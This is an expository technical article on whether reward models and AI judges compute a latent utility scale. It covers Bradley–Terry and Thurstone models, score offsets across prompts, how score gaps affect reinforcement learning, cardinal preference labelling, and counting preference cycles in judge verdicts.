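# Do reward models and AI judges compute a latent utility scale?

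## What would it mean for a judge to have a utility scale?

Reward models and AI judges are neural networks that evaluate text from other AI systems. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers where a person or another model has marked the better one. An AI judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two. Developers use both to rank AI systems and to train new ones, because paying people to make every comparison would be far too expensive.

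Most methods for doing this assume that each answer has a hidden number, which economists would call its utility, and treat each comparison as a noisy reading of those numbers. An evaluator has a latent utility scale if all of its comparisons could follow from one such set of numbers. This definition covers several quite different claims, some very easy to satisfy and others surprising if true.

### An example

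The AI developer Skywork publishes evaluators of both kinds and demonstrates them on the same arithmetic problem. Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 to a friend, buys 1 more, and splits them all equally among herself and her two siblings. How many does each person get? Both answers find that Jane has 9 apples to split. Answer A divides by three and gets 3. Answer B divides by two, gets 4.5, and concludes that each person gets 4.

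Skywork's judge sees both answers in one prompt, with instructions to ignore their order and length, and its verdict should be A. When asked in a different prompt to rate each answer on its own from 1 to 5, the judge gives A a 5 and B a 4. Two of Skywork's reward models also score the pair. The larger one gives A 0.56 and B −8.5, and the smaller one gives them 13.69 and −9.19. All of these results put A first. The gaps between the scores are 1 point, about 9 and about 23, but these results don't show whether the gaps disagree or are only in different units.

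Skywork offers its judge as a way to select data for direct preference optimization, a training method that makes a language model more likely to produce the chosen answer in each pair and less likely to produce the rejected one. This use requires only the judge's verdict on which answer is better. A reward model's score can itself become the target of training, and *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, describes this use in instruction following, reasoning and safety. Leaderboards fit one score per AI system to many pairwise verdicts. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) points out that the same statistical model, Bradley–Terry, underlies both reward modelling and much evaluation by AI judges.

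To say that an evaluator has a utility scale can mean any of the following:

- The ordinal claim: some ranking of the items agrees with all the evaluator's choices.
- The frequency claim: each item has a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often the evaluator chooses one item over the other.
- The interval claim: the difference between two scores measures how much better one item is.
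- The mechanism claim: the network computes a number for each item and uses it to choose.

The ordinal, frequency and interval claims are about the numbers, and each is stronger than the one before. The mechanism claim is about the network, and evidence for the other three does not automatically support it.

### When an order exists

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the theorem that an evaluator has an ordinal utility function over a finite set of items exactly when its preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two items, the evaluator prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C.

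The proof scores each item by the number of items it is at least as good as, counting itself. Suppose the evaluator prefers A to B. By transitivity, A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's count is no lower than B's. A's count also includes A, and B's does not, so A's is strictly higher. If the evaluator is indifferent between two items, their counts are equal. Conversely, any choices that follow from numbers are transitive because the order of numbers is transitive. The scale is only ordinal because any other numbers in the same order, such as the squares of the counts, would represent the choices equally well.

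A prompt that demands A or B guarantees completeness, because the judge must choose. What remains to be tested is whether its choices are transitive and whether it gives the same verdict in both orders. A judge with position bias, a tendency to choose by place in the prompt, will not always do the latter. Transitivity rules out many patterns of choice. Pairwise choices among three items can come out in eight ways, of which six fit a ranking and two are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. With ten items there are 45 comparisons, and only about one pattern in 9.7 million fits a ranking, so a judge that chose at random would almost certainly fail the test.

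Reward models satisfy the ordinal claim by design, because they score each answer alone and comparisons based on those scores cannot cycle for a given prompt. The claim needs testing only for judges that look at two answers side by side.

The theorem applies to a list of choices, however they were made, and the observer builds the numbers from that list afterwards. A judge that always picked the longer answer would have word count as a utility function. A program could also compare any two of the ten answers by looking up the result in a table of an orderly judge's 45 verdicts. It would have the same utility function as that judge without ever holding a number for any single answer. When Chawla and colleagues write of a model's preferences, they mean that its behaviour looks "as if" it came from preference orderings, and they make no claim about mechanism.

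Philosophers and economists have argued over the same gap in humans. On economists' revealed preference view, a preference is just a disposition to choose, and a utility function summarises it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice. The theorem is compatible with both views, so it cannot settle which is right about a given judge.

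### From choices to frequencies

Language models usually sample their output, so a judge may answer the same question differently each time. Rewording the prompt adds more variation. The data are therefore the rates at which the judge chooses each option, and p(A,B) is the probability that it chooses A over B.

The mildest condition on these rates is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least one half, p(A,C) is too. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) explains that this holds exactly when the majority choices fit one overall ordering, with ties allowed. This is the ordinal claim applied to an evaluator that doesn't always make the same choice.

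The frequency claim goes further, and its two classic versions are nearly a century old. In the Thurstone model, from 1927, each item has a mean value μ and a normal spread σ around it. For every comparison the evaluator draws a value for each item and chooses the item with the higher draw. If the draws are independent, then

p(A,B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Most applications give every item the same spread, and then only the difference in means matters.

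The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. Each item has a score s, and

p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Equivalently, the log odds of choosing A over B, log( p(A,B) / p(B,A) ), equal s(A) − s(B). Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Hamilton and colleagues add that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice.

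Reward models get their numbers by fitting Bradley–Terry to labelled pairs. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual training loss for a pair as −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ), where r is the model's output and σ is here the logistic function. A reward model gives the same number every time, so the frequencies describe the choices of the people or models that labelled the training pairs. Read this way, the larger Skywork model's gap of 9.06 implies odds of about 8,600 to 1 in favour of the correct apple answer, and the smaller model's gap of 22.88 implies odds of about 8.6 billion to 1. The two models rank the answers identically, but their implied odds differ by a factor of about a million, and no experiment could collect enough comparisons to check the larger figure.

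Even if the Bradley–Terry model fits a judge's choices well, we still wouldn't know what process produced them. Hamilton and colleagues collect more than a dozen derivations of the model, and several describe processes with little in common. In one, the larger of two noisy draws wins, and the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which arises from taking the largest of many random stimuli. In another, two teams score at random at fixed rates and the first to score wins. A sudden-death shoot-out also produces the model.

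### Conditions that a single score must meet

Any model in which a score difference fixes the choice rate, whatever the exact curve, implies strong stochastic transitivity: if p(A,B) ≥ 1/2 and p(B,C) ≥ 1/2, then

p(A,C) ≥ max{ p(A,B), p(B,C) }

In words, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. *To stay discovered* (2018) proves that this condition holds exactly when the items can be ordered so that, against any fixed opponent, a higher item wins at least as often as a lower one.

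In the Thurstone model, strong stochastic transitivity can fail when items have different spreads, even though each item has a single mean. For example, if A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 5, then A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 58% of the time, but A beats C only 65% of the time. A judge might show this pattern if it scores two answers consistently and the third very inconsistently. Tests that use strong stochastic transitivity therefore check for a single score with the same noise for every item.

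The condition is also weaker than having a score. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) show this with four cars in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*. If the choices come from a single score, and a buyer prefers car 1 to car 2 more strongly than car 3 to car 4, then the buyer must also prefer car 1 to car 3 more strongly than car 2 to car 4 (both mean that the scores of 1 and 4 add up to more than those of 2 and 3). Now suppose the buyer always takes the more economical car when the gap in fuel economy is large, and otherwise goes by comfort, with some noise. The buyer picks 1 over 2 six times out of eight and 3 over 4 five times out of eight, so the first preference is stronger, as required. But the buyer picks 1 over 3 seven times out of eight and 2 over 4 every time, because of these two pairs, only 2 and 4 have a large gap in fuel economy. The cars can still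 be ranked consistently from 1 to 4, but no single score yields these rates, because the buyer uses two criteria and the pair determines which one decides. An AI judge could easily do the same with accuracy and style.

Human choices are a useful benchmark for AI judges. Shah and colleagues cite experiments from 1959 onwards in which people's choices violated parametric models such as Bradley–Terry and Thurstone but usually satisfied strong stochastic transitivity. An AI judge that failed only Bradley–Terry would therefore be choosing much as people do, while one that also failed strong stochastic transitivity would be more unusual.

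Bradley–Terry has a signature of its own. Take any closed loop of items, say A to B to C and back to A, and add up the log odds of each item against the next. If scores exist, the sum is

(s(A) − s(B)) + (s(B) − s(C)) + (s(C) − s(A)) = 0

and the same cancellation happens around a loop of any length. *The Network HHD* (2020), a mathematical study of competition, proves the converse too: if the log odds sum to zero around every loop, Bradley–Terry scores exist. To find them, give one item the score zero. Give every other item the sum of the log odds along any chain of comparisons that leads from it to the first. Because every loop sums to zero, all chains give the same answer. Adding a constant to all the scores changes no prediction, so only differences carry meaning. The method needs rates strictly between 0 and 1, since log odds are infinite at either end, and that is a nuisance with any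 judge that returns the same verdict every time.

Transitive choices can be far from meeting this condition. In an example from *The Network HHD*, A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 99%, and A beats C 51%. These choices rank A first, B second and C third, but under Bradley–Terry the first two rates imply that A beats C about 99.99% of the time.

### Four possible results for one triple

As a less extreme case, suppose a judge chooses A over B in 70% of trials and B over C in 70%. Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain, so two steps at 7 to 3 give odds of 49 to 9 for A over C, a predicted rate of 84.5%. The Thurstone model with equal spreads predicts 85.3%. Even if the other two rates were known exactly, it would take about 8,000 trials of A against C to separate these predictions by two standard errors, so for most purposes the two models can be treated as one hypothesis.

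If A beats C 75% of the time, both models are wrong. The order A, B, C still holds, as does strong stochastic transitivity, since 75% is more than 70%. A single score per item may also still fit, with a different curve for converting score differences into rates. Chawla and colleagues use one such curve, in which the judge chooses at random, with equal odds, some fraction of the time and follows Bradley–Terry the rest of the time. With that fraction at 48%, the three rates are almost exactly 70%, 70% and 75%.

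If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time, the majority preferences still rank A above B above C, but no set of scores has differences that account for the rates. The score difference between A and C would have to be larger than the one between A and B, yet A beats C less often than it beats B. This rules out every model with one score and the same noise for each item, because in those models the win rate rises with the score difference. Giving the items different spreads in the Thurstone model does not help here, because A's win rate over C would still have to be at least as high as the lower of the other two rates, and both are 70%.

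If the judge chooses A over C only 40% of the time, even an ordinal scale doesn't fit, because the judge usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. The judge need not be choosing haphazardly, because it could be following a consistent ranking on each occasion. Suppose it ranks the options A > B > C on 40% of occasions, B > C > A on 30%, and C > A > B on 30%. It would then choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 40% of the time. The 40% result therefore rules out a single ranking but not a mixture of several, which is the explanation that Chawla and colleagues favour for the cycles they observe.

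All of this assumes enough trials. With 100 comparisons of A against C, the standard error is between 4 and 5 percentage points, so an observed 60% is only about two standard errors below 70%, and an observed 40% is about two below 50%. The real uncertainty is larger because the other two rates also have error.

### How much better

A gap of 0.847 between two Bradley–Terry scores corresponds to a 70% choice rate anywhere on the scale. The interval claim is that gaps also measure how much better one item is than another, but choice rates are a poor guide to that. If two copies of an essay differ only by a single typing error, a careful judge might choose the clean copy 99 times in 100, though it is barely better. Given two essays on different subjects, the same judge might choose the considerably stronger one only 80 times in 100, because the comparison is harder. Choice rates measure how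 reliably an evaluator tells two items apart, which tracks the size of the difference only if the noise is comparable from pair to pair. The apple problem partly illustrates this. Skywork's judge put the wrong answer one step below the right one on a five-point scale, while its reward models' scores, read as log odds, imply that the right answer would almost certainly be chosen.

Measuring how much someone prefers one option to another requires questions whose answers depend on that amount. The classical method, from Frank Ramsey and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses lotteries. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent between a trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way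 up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff represent this, and so do 1, 4 and 5, because the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Once those are chosen, the traveller's preferences determine the rest of the scale.

Money can serve the same purpose. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) use it to test the interval claim experimentally. They describe a person's tastes to a language model and ask for the most that person would pay for an item. Separately, they name two items with their prices and ask how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. If the replies reflect a single dollar value for each item, the two methods must agree on average. The amounts must also add up. If swapping A for B is worth $20 and swapping B for C is worth $30, then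 swapping A for C should be worth $50. A reply of $25 would preserve the order of the items but be inconsistent with the other two amounts. Ford and colleagues note that turning AI judgments into scalar rewards raises the same question, but they do not test it.

Reinforcement learning against a reward model pushes up the average score over many sampled answers, so a developer who uses it is assuming, knowingly or not, that the scores form an interval scale. Averages of ordinal numbers are meaningless, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia shows. An even chance of 2 or 4 averages 3, which is more than the 2.5 from an even chance of 0 or 5. If only the order matters, we can replace the 5 with a 10. This changes no preference between individual items, but it raises the second average to 5 and reverses the comparison.

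### Whether the network computes the number

The mechanism claim can fail while the others hold, as with the program that has a table of verdicts, or hold while the others fail. For example, a network might compute a value for each answer and use both values, but then add a bonus for whichever answer came first, or for some feature that matters only in certain pairs. Its choices could then cycle even though an internal scale helped produce them. Claims about choices and claims about mechanism therefore need separate evidence.

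A reward model computes a number for each answer by design, and its users compare answers by those numbers, so the open question is what the number measures. An AI judge reads both answers in one prompt and gives a verdict. It may total the merits of each answer and then compare the totals, or it may compare the answers point by point without computing totals.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) has a model choose which of two tasks to complete, over many pairs, and fits a utility to each task from the choices. It then trains a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, to predict those utilities. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The paper proposes three conditions for calling this direction an evaluative representation: it should predict the model's preferences across tasks and contexts, respond differently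 to a task when the model's evaluation of that task changes, and alter the model's choices when the experimenters push the activations along it. Only the third condition bears directly on whether the network uses the direction. Prediction alone is weak evidence, because a probe could succeed by picking up a task's topic or difficulty if these correlate with the choices.

### Judged quality and a model's own preferences

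In those experiments the model chose what to do rather than judging which of two answers was better, and this difference affects how well the results apply to judges. Asking a language model which of two jokes is funnier calls for a judgment of quality. Asking which one a particular user would like more calls for a prediction about someone else, and asking which one it would rather write calls for the model's own preference. The model may rank the same jokes differently for each question. Other experiments have a model choose which of two states of the world it would prefer, so they also concern its own preferences.

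Published work often uses "preference" for all of these. Chawla and colleagues apply it to four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two American cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The questions about cities and isotopes have correct answers, determined by a scale outside the model. A judge that knew the populations would choose transitively because populations are numbers, so its consistency would be evidence of knowledge, not of a utility. Cycles on such questions point to confusion about particular cities or isotopes, while cycles on the jokes or moral dilemmas may come from competing standards.

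Judging answers falls somewhere between these cases. Unlike the apple problem, most requests for an essay or advice have no correct result. Experiments on a model's own preferences can show that a language model is able to represent value as a number and act on it. Separate tests on models acting as judges are needed to find out whether they do the same when comparing two answers to someone else's question.

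## Does a reward model's score measure more than a ranking?

A reward model scores each answer alone, so its choices always fit a ranking, but that doesn't show whether the sizes of its scores mean anything. Skywork's two reward models both score the right answer to the apple problem higher, one by about 9 points and the other by about 23. These margins come from how developers train such models and can't be derived from the ranking.

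### Where the score comes from

A reward model usually begins as an ordinary language model. Such a model reads text in short units called tokens, and its last layer turns its activations into a probability for every possible next token. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI describes the reward model behind InstructGPT, an early AI assistant. OpenAI removed that last layer and trained the network to output a single number instead. Later models follow the same plan. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a collection of human comparisons, starts from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and adds a layer that converts the activations at the end of the answer into a score. In the simplest version this layer is linear:

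r(x,y) = w · h(x,y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and h(x,y) is the list of the network's activations after it has processed both. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b along with the rest of the network.

OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Training lowers the Bradley–Terry loss on these pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, treats this as the canonical method, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that it amounts to logistic regression on score differences. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2, and 0.007 when it leads by 5. Training on a single pair would therefore keep widening the gap between its scores, but the gradient would shrink as the gap grew.

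With this design, even a network with random weights would pass every test for cycles, and every swap test too, since neither answer is presented first. The model returns a ranking even when its training labels contain cycles. We therefore learn nothing new about the model, or about the people whose choices it learned from, by finding that it is transitive.

### A separate zero for every prompt

Suppose a reward model adds some amount C(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x, with a different amount for each prompt. For any two answers A and B to the same prompt,

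(r(x,A) + C(x)) − (r(x,B) + C(x)) = r(x,A) − r(x,B)

The training loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. A model could add 100 points to every answer to the apple problem and subtract 50 from every answer about gardening without changing the loss. The labels therefore can't determine whether an apple answer with a score of 3 is better than a gardening answer with a score of 2. A trained model still outputs both scores, but the offset between the two prompts comes from its starting weights and from how it generalises. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

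This causes trouble when developers combine several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used groups of five in *Helping or Herding?* to reduce reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors. One cautious way to combine the scores is to take the lowest for each answer. Suppose one model gives answers A and B scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 3. The lowest scores are 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. If the second model's constant is 10 points higher, it gives 10 and 13, the lowest scores become 2 and 1, and A wins. Eisenstein and colleagues deal with this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls their average towards zero. This gives all the models a common convention for the constant, but it doesn't show how answers to different prompts compare, because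 it pulls the average for two excellent answers towards zero just as it does for two terrible ones.

OpenAI made an even simpler adjustment for InstructGPT, shifting all scores so that answers written by its labellers averaged zero. This left the offsets between prompts unchanged. Training of this kind doesn't justify a rule such as "accept any answer that scores above 3". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) adds that a single score is not the probability that an answer is correct, and that applications that need a probability must add a calibration step.

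Comparing answers to different prompts would supply the missing information. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the theory allows labellers to make such comparisons. They also prove that, if scores follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak, labels on cross-prompt pairs would be right at least as often as labels on same-prompt pairs, because the scores differ more on average. This assumes that people can sensibly compare how good a recipe is as a recipe with how good a proof is as a proof.

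### When the size of a gap matters

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so any change that preserves the order leaves the selection the same. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model which orders every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n sampling.

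Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps, because it pushes up an average score. Developers usually include a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which limits reward hacking. Training then maximises

average score − λ × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and λ is the weight of the penalty. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the solution for a model flexible enough to adopt any probabilities:

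new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp( r(x,y) / λ ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding C(x) to the scores multiplies every answer's term by the same factor, which Z(x) cancels. The arbitrary zero therefore doesn't affect the probabilities, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves. The score is always divided by λ, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty.

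Other changes to the scores have effects that no choice of penalty can undo. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give answers A, B and C, and λ is 1. Four sets of scores with the same order lead to these probabilities:

| Scores of A, B and C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 4, 2, 0 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 4, 1, 0 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 49.0% | 44.4% | 6.6% |

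Doubling the scores from 2, 1, 0 to 4, 2, 0 has the same effect as halving the penalty. Changing them to 4, 1, 0 or 2, 1.9, 0 alters one gap relative to the other, and no value of λ reproduces those results from 2, 1, 0. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only get the order right, since any increasing function of the true reward has the same best answer. That is enough for best-of-n, but not for penalised training. On the apple problem, the smaller Skywork model's gap is 2.5 times the larger model's, so making the penalty 2.5 times as heavy for the smaller model would cancel the difference. If the ratio varies from pair to pair, training with the two models would produce different assistants even where the models agree on every ranking.

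The gaps between scores also affect how fast a language model learns. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound on the time rises tenfold. They tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a public reward model as the true reward. One training signal kept the true reward's order but shrank its gaps, so it ranked every pair correctly. Five ordinary reward models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly. The signal with smaller gaps still raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did, even after the researchers put all the scores on a common scale.

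But gaps can help training without being accurate. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the ordinary reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from such a model levelled off sooner and could reverse. The experiment shows that magnitudes affect the outcome, but it doesn't show whether Bradley–Terry training gets them right.

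### Asking people what an answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked people directly how strongly they preferred one chatbot answer to another. For each pair of answers, five labellers stated the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. No money changed hands, and for some of the data the labellers used a reference improvement as the unit instead of dollars. They made more than 25,000 judgments, which took 6% to 10% longer than plain choices. In one pair with a high value, 6.34, the better answer explained common data structures and the worse one was only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a value of 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly and one was a little more formal.

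Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one. Whitfill and Slocum point out that Bradley–Terry therefore gives this improvement the same large gap as replacing dangerous medical advice with sound advice. The size of the gap matters because training involves trade-offs between prompts. Suppose one assistant corrects a dangerous medical answer, an improvement worth 100, while another polishes the style of two other answers, worth 0.2 each. The second assistant wins two comparisons out of three but is far worse overall.

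They also prove that no algorithm can always choose the better assistant from such comparisons. Suppose two developers agree on the better answer to each of two prompts but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm must give both of them the same assistant. If one assistant does better on the first prompt and the other on the second, one developer gets the wrong one. Another of their theorems identifies which changes to a score are harmless when choosing between assistants. A developer can shift the zero for each prompt separately by adding a different constant, but the unit must be the same across prompts, so any rescaling has to multiply all the scores by the same positive number.

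The empirical test used direct preference optimization rather than a separate reward model. This training gives a language model an implicit score for each answer, proportional to the log of the ratio of the answer's probability after training to its probability before. Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the choices alone, with the Bradley–Terry loss, and another to match the stated amounts. On new pairs, the second model's score gaps predicted the amounts with a 56% lower mean squared error. This is some evidence that the amounts contain information the first model did not learn from the choices. But the second model was trained to predict the amounts, and squared error also penalises gaps that are in the right proportions but the wrong units.

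They also report that the amounts cluster more tightly around zero than a logistic distribution would, and treat this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. This evidence is weaker, because Bradley–Terry requires logistic noise for each pair but does not restrict how the gaps vary across pairs.

In a more direct test, labellers said which of two assistants they preferred overall, when the assistants differed on only three prompts. Across 401 trials, training on stated amounts favoured the labeller's preferred assistant 90% of the time, against 83% for training on choices. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. When the researchers trained full-sized models on the real judgments, both methods favoured the preferred answer in about 51% of new pairs. When pairs with larger stated amounts counted for more, the figures were 56.7% for amounts and 52.8% for choices.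 On pairs that differed mainly in style, training on choices did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%. Training on amounts therefore changed which pairs the model got right far more than it changed the total number it got right. These results come from only five labellers, who agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set.

### What disagreement reveals

Choice frequencies carry information about how far apart two answers are in value if labellers find close pairs harder to rank. Sun and colleagues base their defence of Bradley–Terry on this assumption. In their model, each answer has a fixed true value, each labeller adds a personal bias to it, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. The closer two answers are in value, the more often a labeller's bias reverses their order.

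Training can then recover the distance from conflicting labels. Suppose the data include 100 very similar pairs, and labellers prefer the first kind of answer in 70 of them. If g is the gap between the model's scores for the two kinds of answer, each of those 70 labels pushes g up in proportion to 1 − σ(g), and each of the other 30 pushes it down in proportion to σ(g). These balance when σ(g) is 0.7, so g is about 0.85. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's score differences converge on the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, provided the true reward is sufficiently smooth. Conflicting labels are common. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

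Getting "enough comparisons" is difficult because preference datasets usually contain each pair only once. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, had 1.7 million comparisons for scoring 130 AI systems. A reward model typically has half as many comparisons as answers, so it must use information from similar pairs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) explains that neural networks can do this because they tend to give similar answers similar scores. Without that tendency, training on a pair with a single label would push the gap between its two scores towards infinity. In the paper's simulations with known utilities, ordinary Bradley–Terry training recovered some information about distance, as measured by the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the gaps. This measure ignores both the units and the order of the answers.

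The spelling error is a harder case for the defence. Sun and colleagues assume that the chance of a correct label depends only on the difference in value, but almost everyone notices an obvious spelling error, even though it makes little difference to value. So the dispute with Whitfill and Slocum is partly about the factual question of whether the differences that are easy to see are also the ones that matter. That seems plausible when two answers have the same kind of fault, such as a small and a large arithmetic error, but much less plausible when one has a spelling error and the other a medical error.

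Differences between labellers also make a score gap ambiguous. A gap of 0.85 could mean that everyone slightly prefers the first answer and chooses with some noise. It could also mean that 70% of labellers firmly want short answers and 30% just as firmly want long ones, in which case the gap measures the size of the majority. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues more generally that pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral human preference. The score reflects a rule for combining their preferences, which depends on who did the labelling and on the loss function.

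### Training on the strength of preferences

If single choices give little information about how far apart two answers are, developers can also ask labellers how strongly they prefer the better one and multiply each pair's loss by that strength rating. *HelpSteer3-Preference* uses this scaled loss, citing earlier results in which it outperformed both the plain loss and a version that requires wider score gaps for stronger preferences.

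ResponseRank uses less explicit signals of preference strength, such as how quickly a labeller chose or how many labellers agreed. Five seconds may be fast for one labeller and slow for another, so the method ranks comparisons from strongest to weakest only within a group, such as one labeller's choices, and uses only their order. It then trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps. It also adds an artificial item with a gap of zero at the bottom of every ranking, which pushes the model to score the preferred answer in each pair higher than the other. For a group with one comparison, the loss is identical to the Bradley–Terry loss.

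In simulations, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry training while using 61% to 83% as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested it on MultiPref, a dataset with four human judgments for each pair of answers. Using agreement among the four labellers as the signal raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. Using the labellers' own ratings of each preference as slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41), and using response times did not help. The researchers suspect that response times were uninformative because labellers also had to fill in categories and justifications.

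These results give some support to the defence of Bradley–Terry, because the most useful signal was agreement among four labellers, which is itself a choice frequency. However, the stated strengths had only two levels, so they were a coarse test of cardinal ratings. RewardBench 2 measures whether a model picks the right answers, and without true utilities for real text, nobody could check whether the score gaps had improved.

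### Grades in place of a single number

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) changes the form of the score. Its reward model keeps the language model's last layer, reads the prompt and one answer, and assigns a probability to each grade from 1 to 9. These are the probabilities that the language model gives to the nine digits as its next token, rescaled to add up to 1. To compare two answers, the method imagines drawing a grade for each and computes the chance that the preferred answer's grade is higher:

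P(A over B) = Σ p(A has grade i) × p(B has a grade below i)

Training raises this probability for each labelled pair. The idea is close to the Thurstone model, but the distributions can take any shape. A distribution with two peaks, for instance, could represent labellers split between loving and hating an answer. The continuous version reduces to Bradley–Terry when every answer's value follows a Gumbel distribution of the same width.

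Comparisons alone still do not fix the scale's zero point. If both answers' distributions move up by one grade and stay within the range, P(A over B) does not change. The paper therefore adds labels of good, normal and bad, which tie answers to grades 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3. A grade then has a meaning that does not depend on the other answers in the comparison, so grades can be compared between prompts.

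The gains in accuracy are modest. On a 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the new loss with Bradley–Terry lowered benchmark results by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points. On a role-play test, a smaller model scored 66.3% with Bradley–Terry, 68.1% with graded distributions, and 70.2% when quality labels were added. The quality labels had mixed effects on four general benchmarks, and the 32-billion-parameter model's average fell from 74.2% to 73.9%. The paper attributes this to rough labels, which came mostly from an AI. Calibration improved much more, with the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy falling from 10.6% to 5.2% when the quality labels were added.

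The method computes the reward as the average of the nine grades, weighted by their probabilities, so equal chances of a 1 and a 9 give the same reward as a certain 5. This treats the steps between grades as equal. The training loss uses only whether one grade is higher than another, and the quality labels distinguish only three broad bands, so neither gives any reason to think that the step from 4 to 5 is worth as much as the step from 8 to 9.

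## How often do AI judges contradict themselves in cycles?

A reward model can't produce a cycle, but an AI judge that reads two answers side by side can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which combines verdicts from several judges, calls such cycles a pervasive problem. Published rates of contradiction range from zero to almost 30%, but much of that spread comes from researchers counting different things.

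### Counting triples

Researchers look for cycles among three items at a time. If the judge has compared every pair, this is enough, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If it prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if it prefers A to C, then A, C and D do.

A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples on average, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. That rate is the baseline for interpreting any measured rate.

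Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith worked out in 1940 how to count cycles without inspecting each triple. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply their method to AI judges. In a triple that is not a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with s wins is therefore the top item in s(s − 1)/2 triples, and for n items

number of cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

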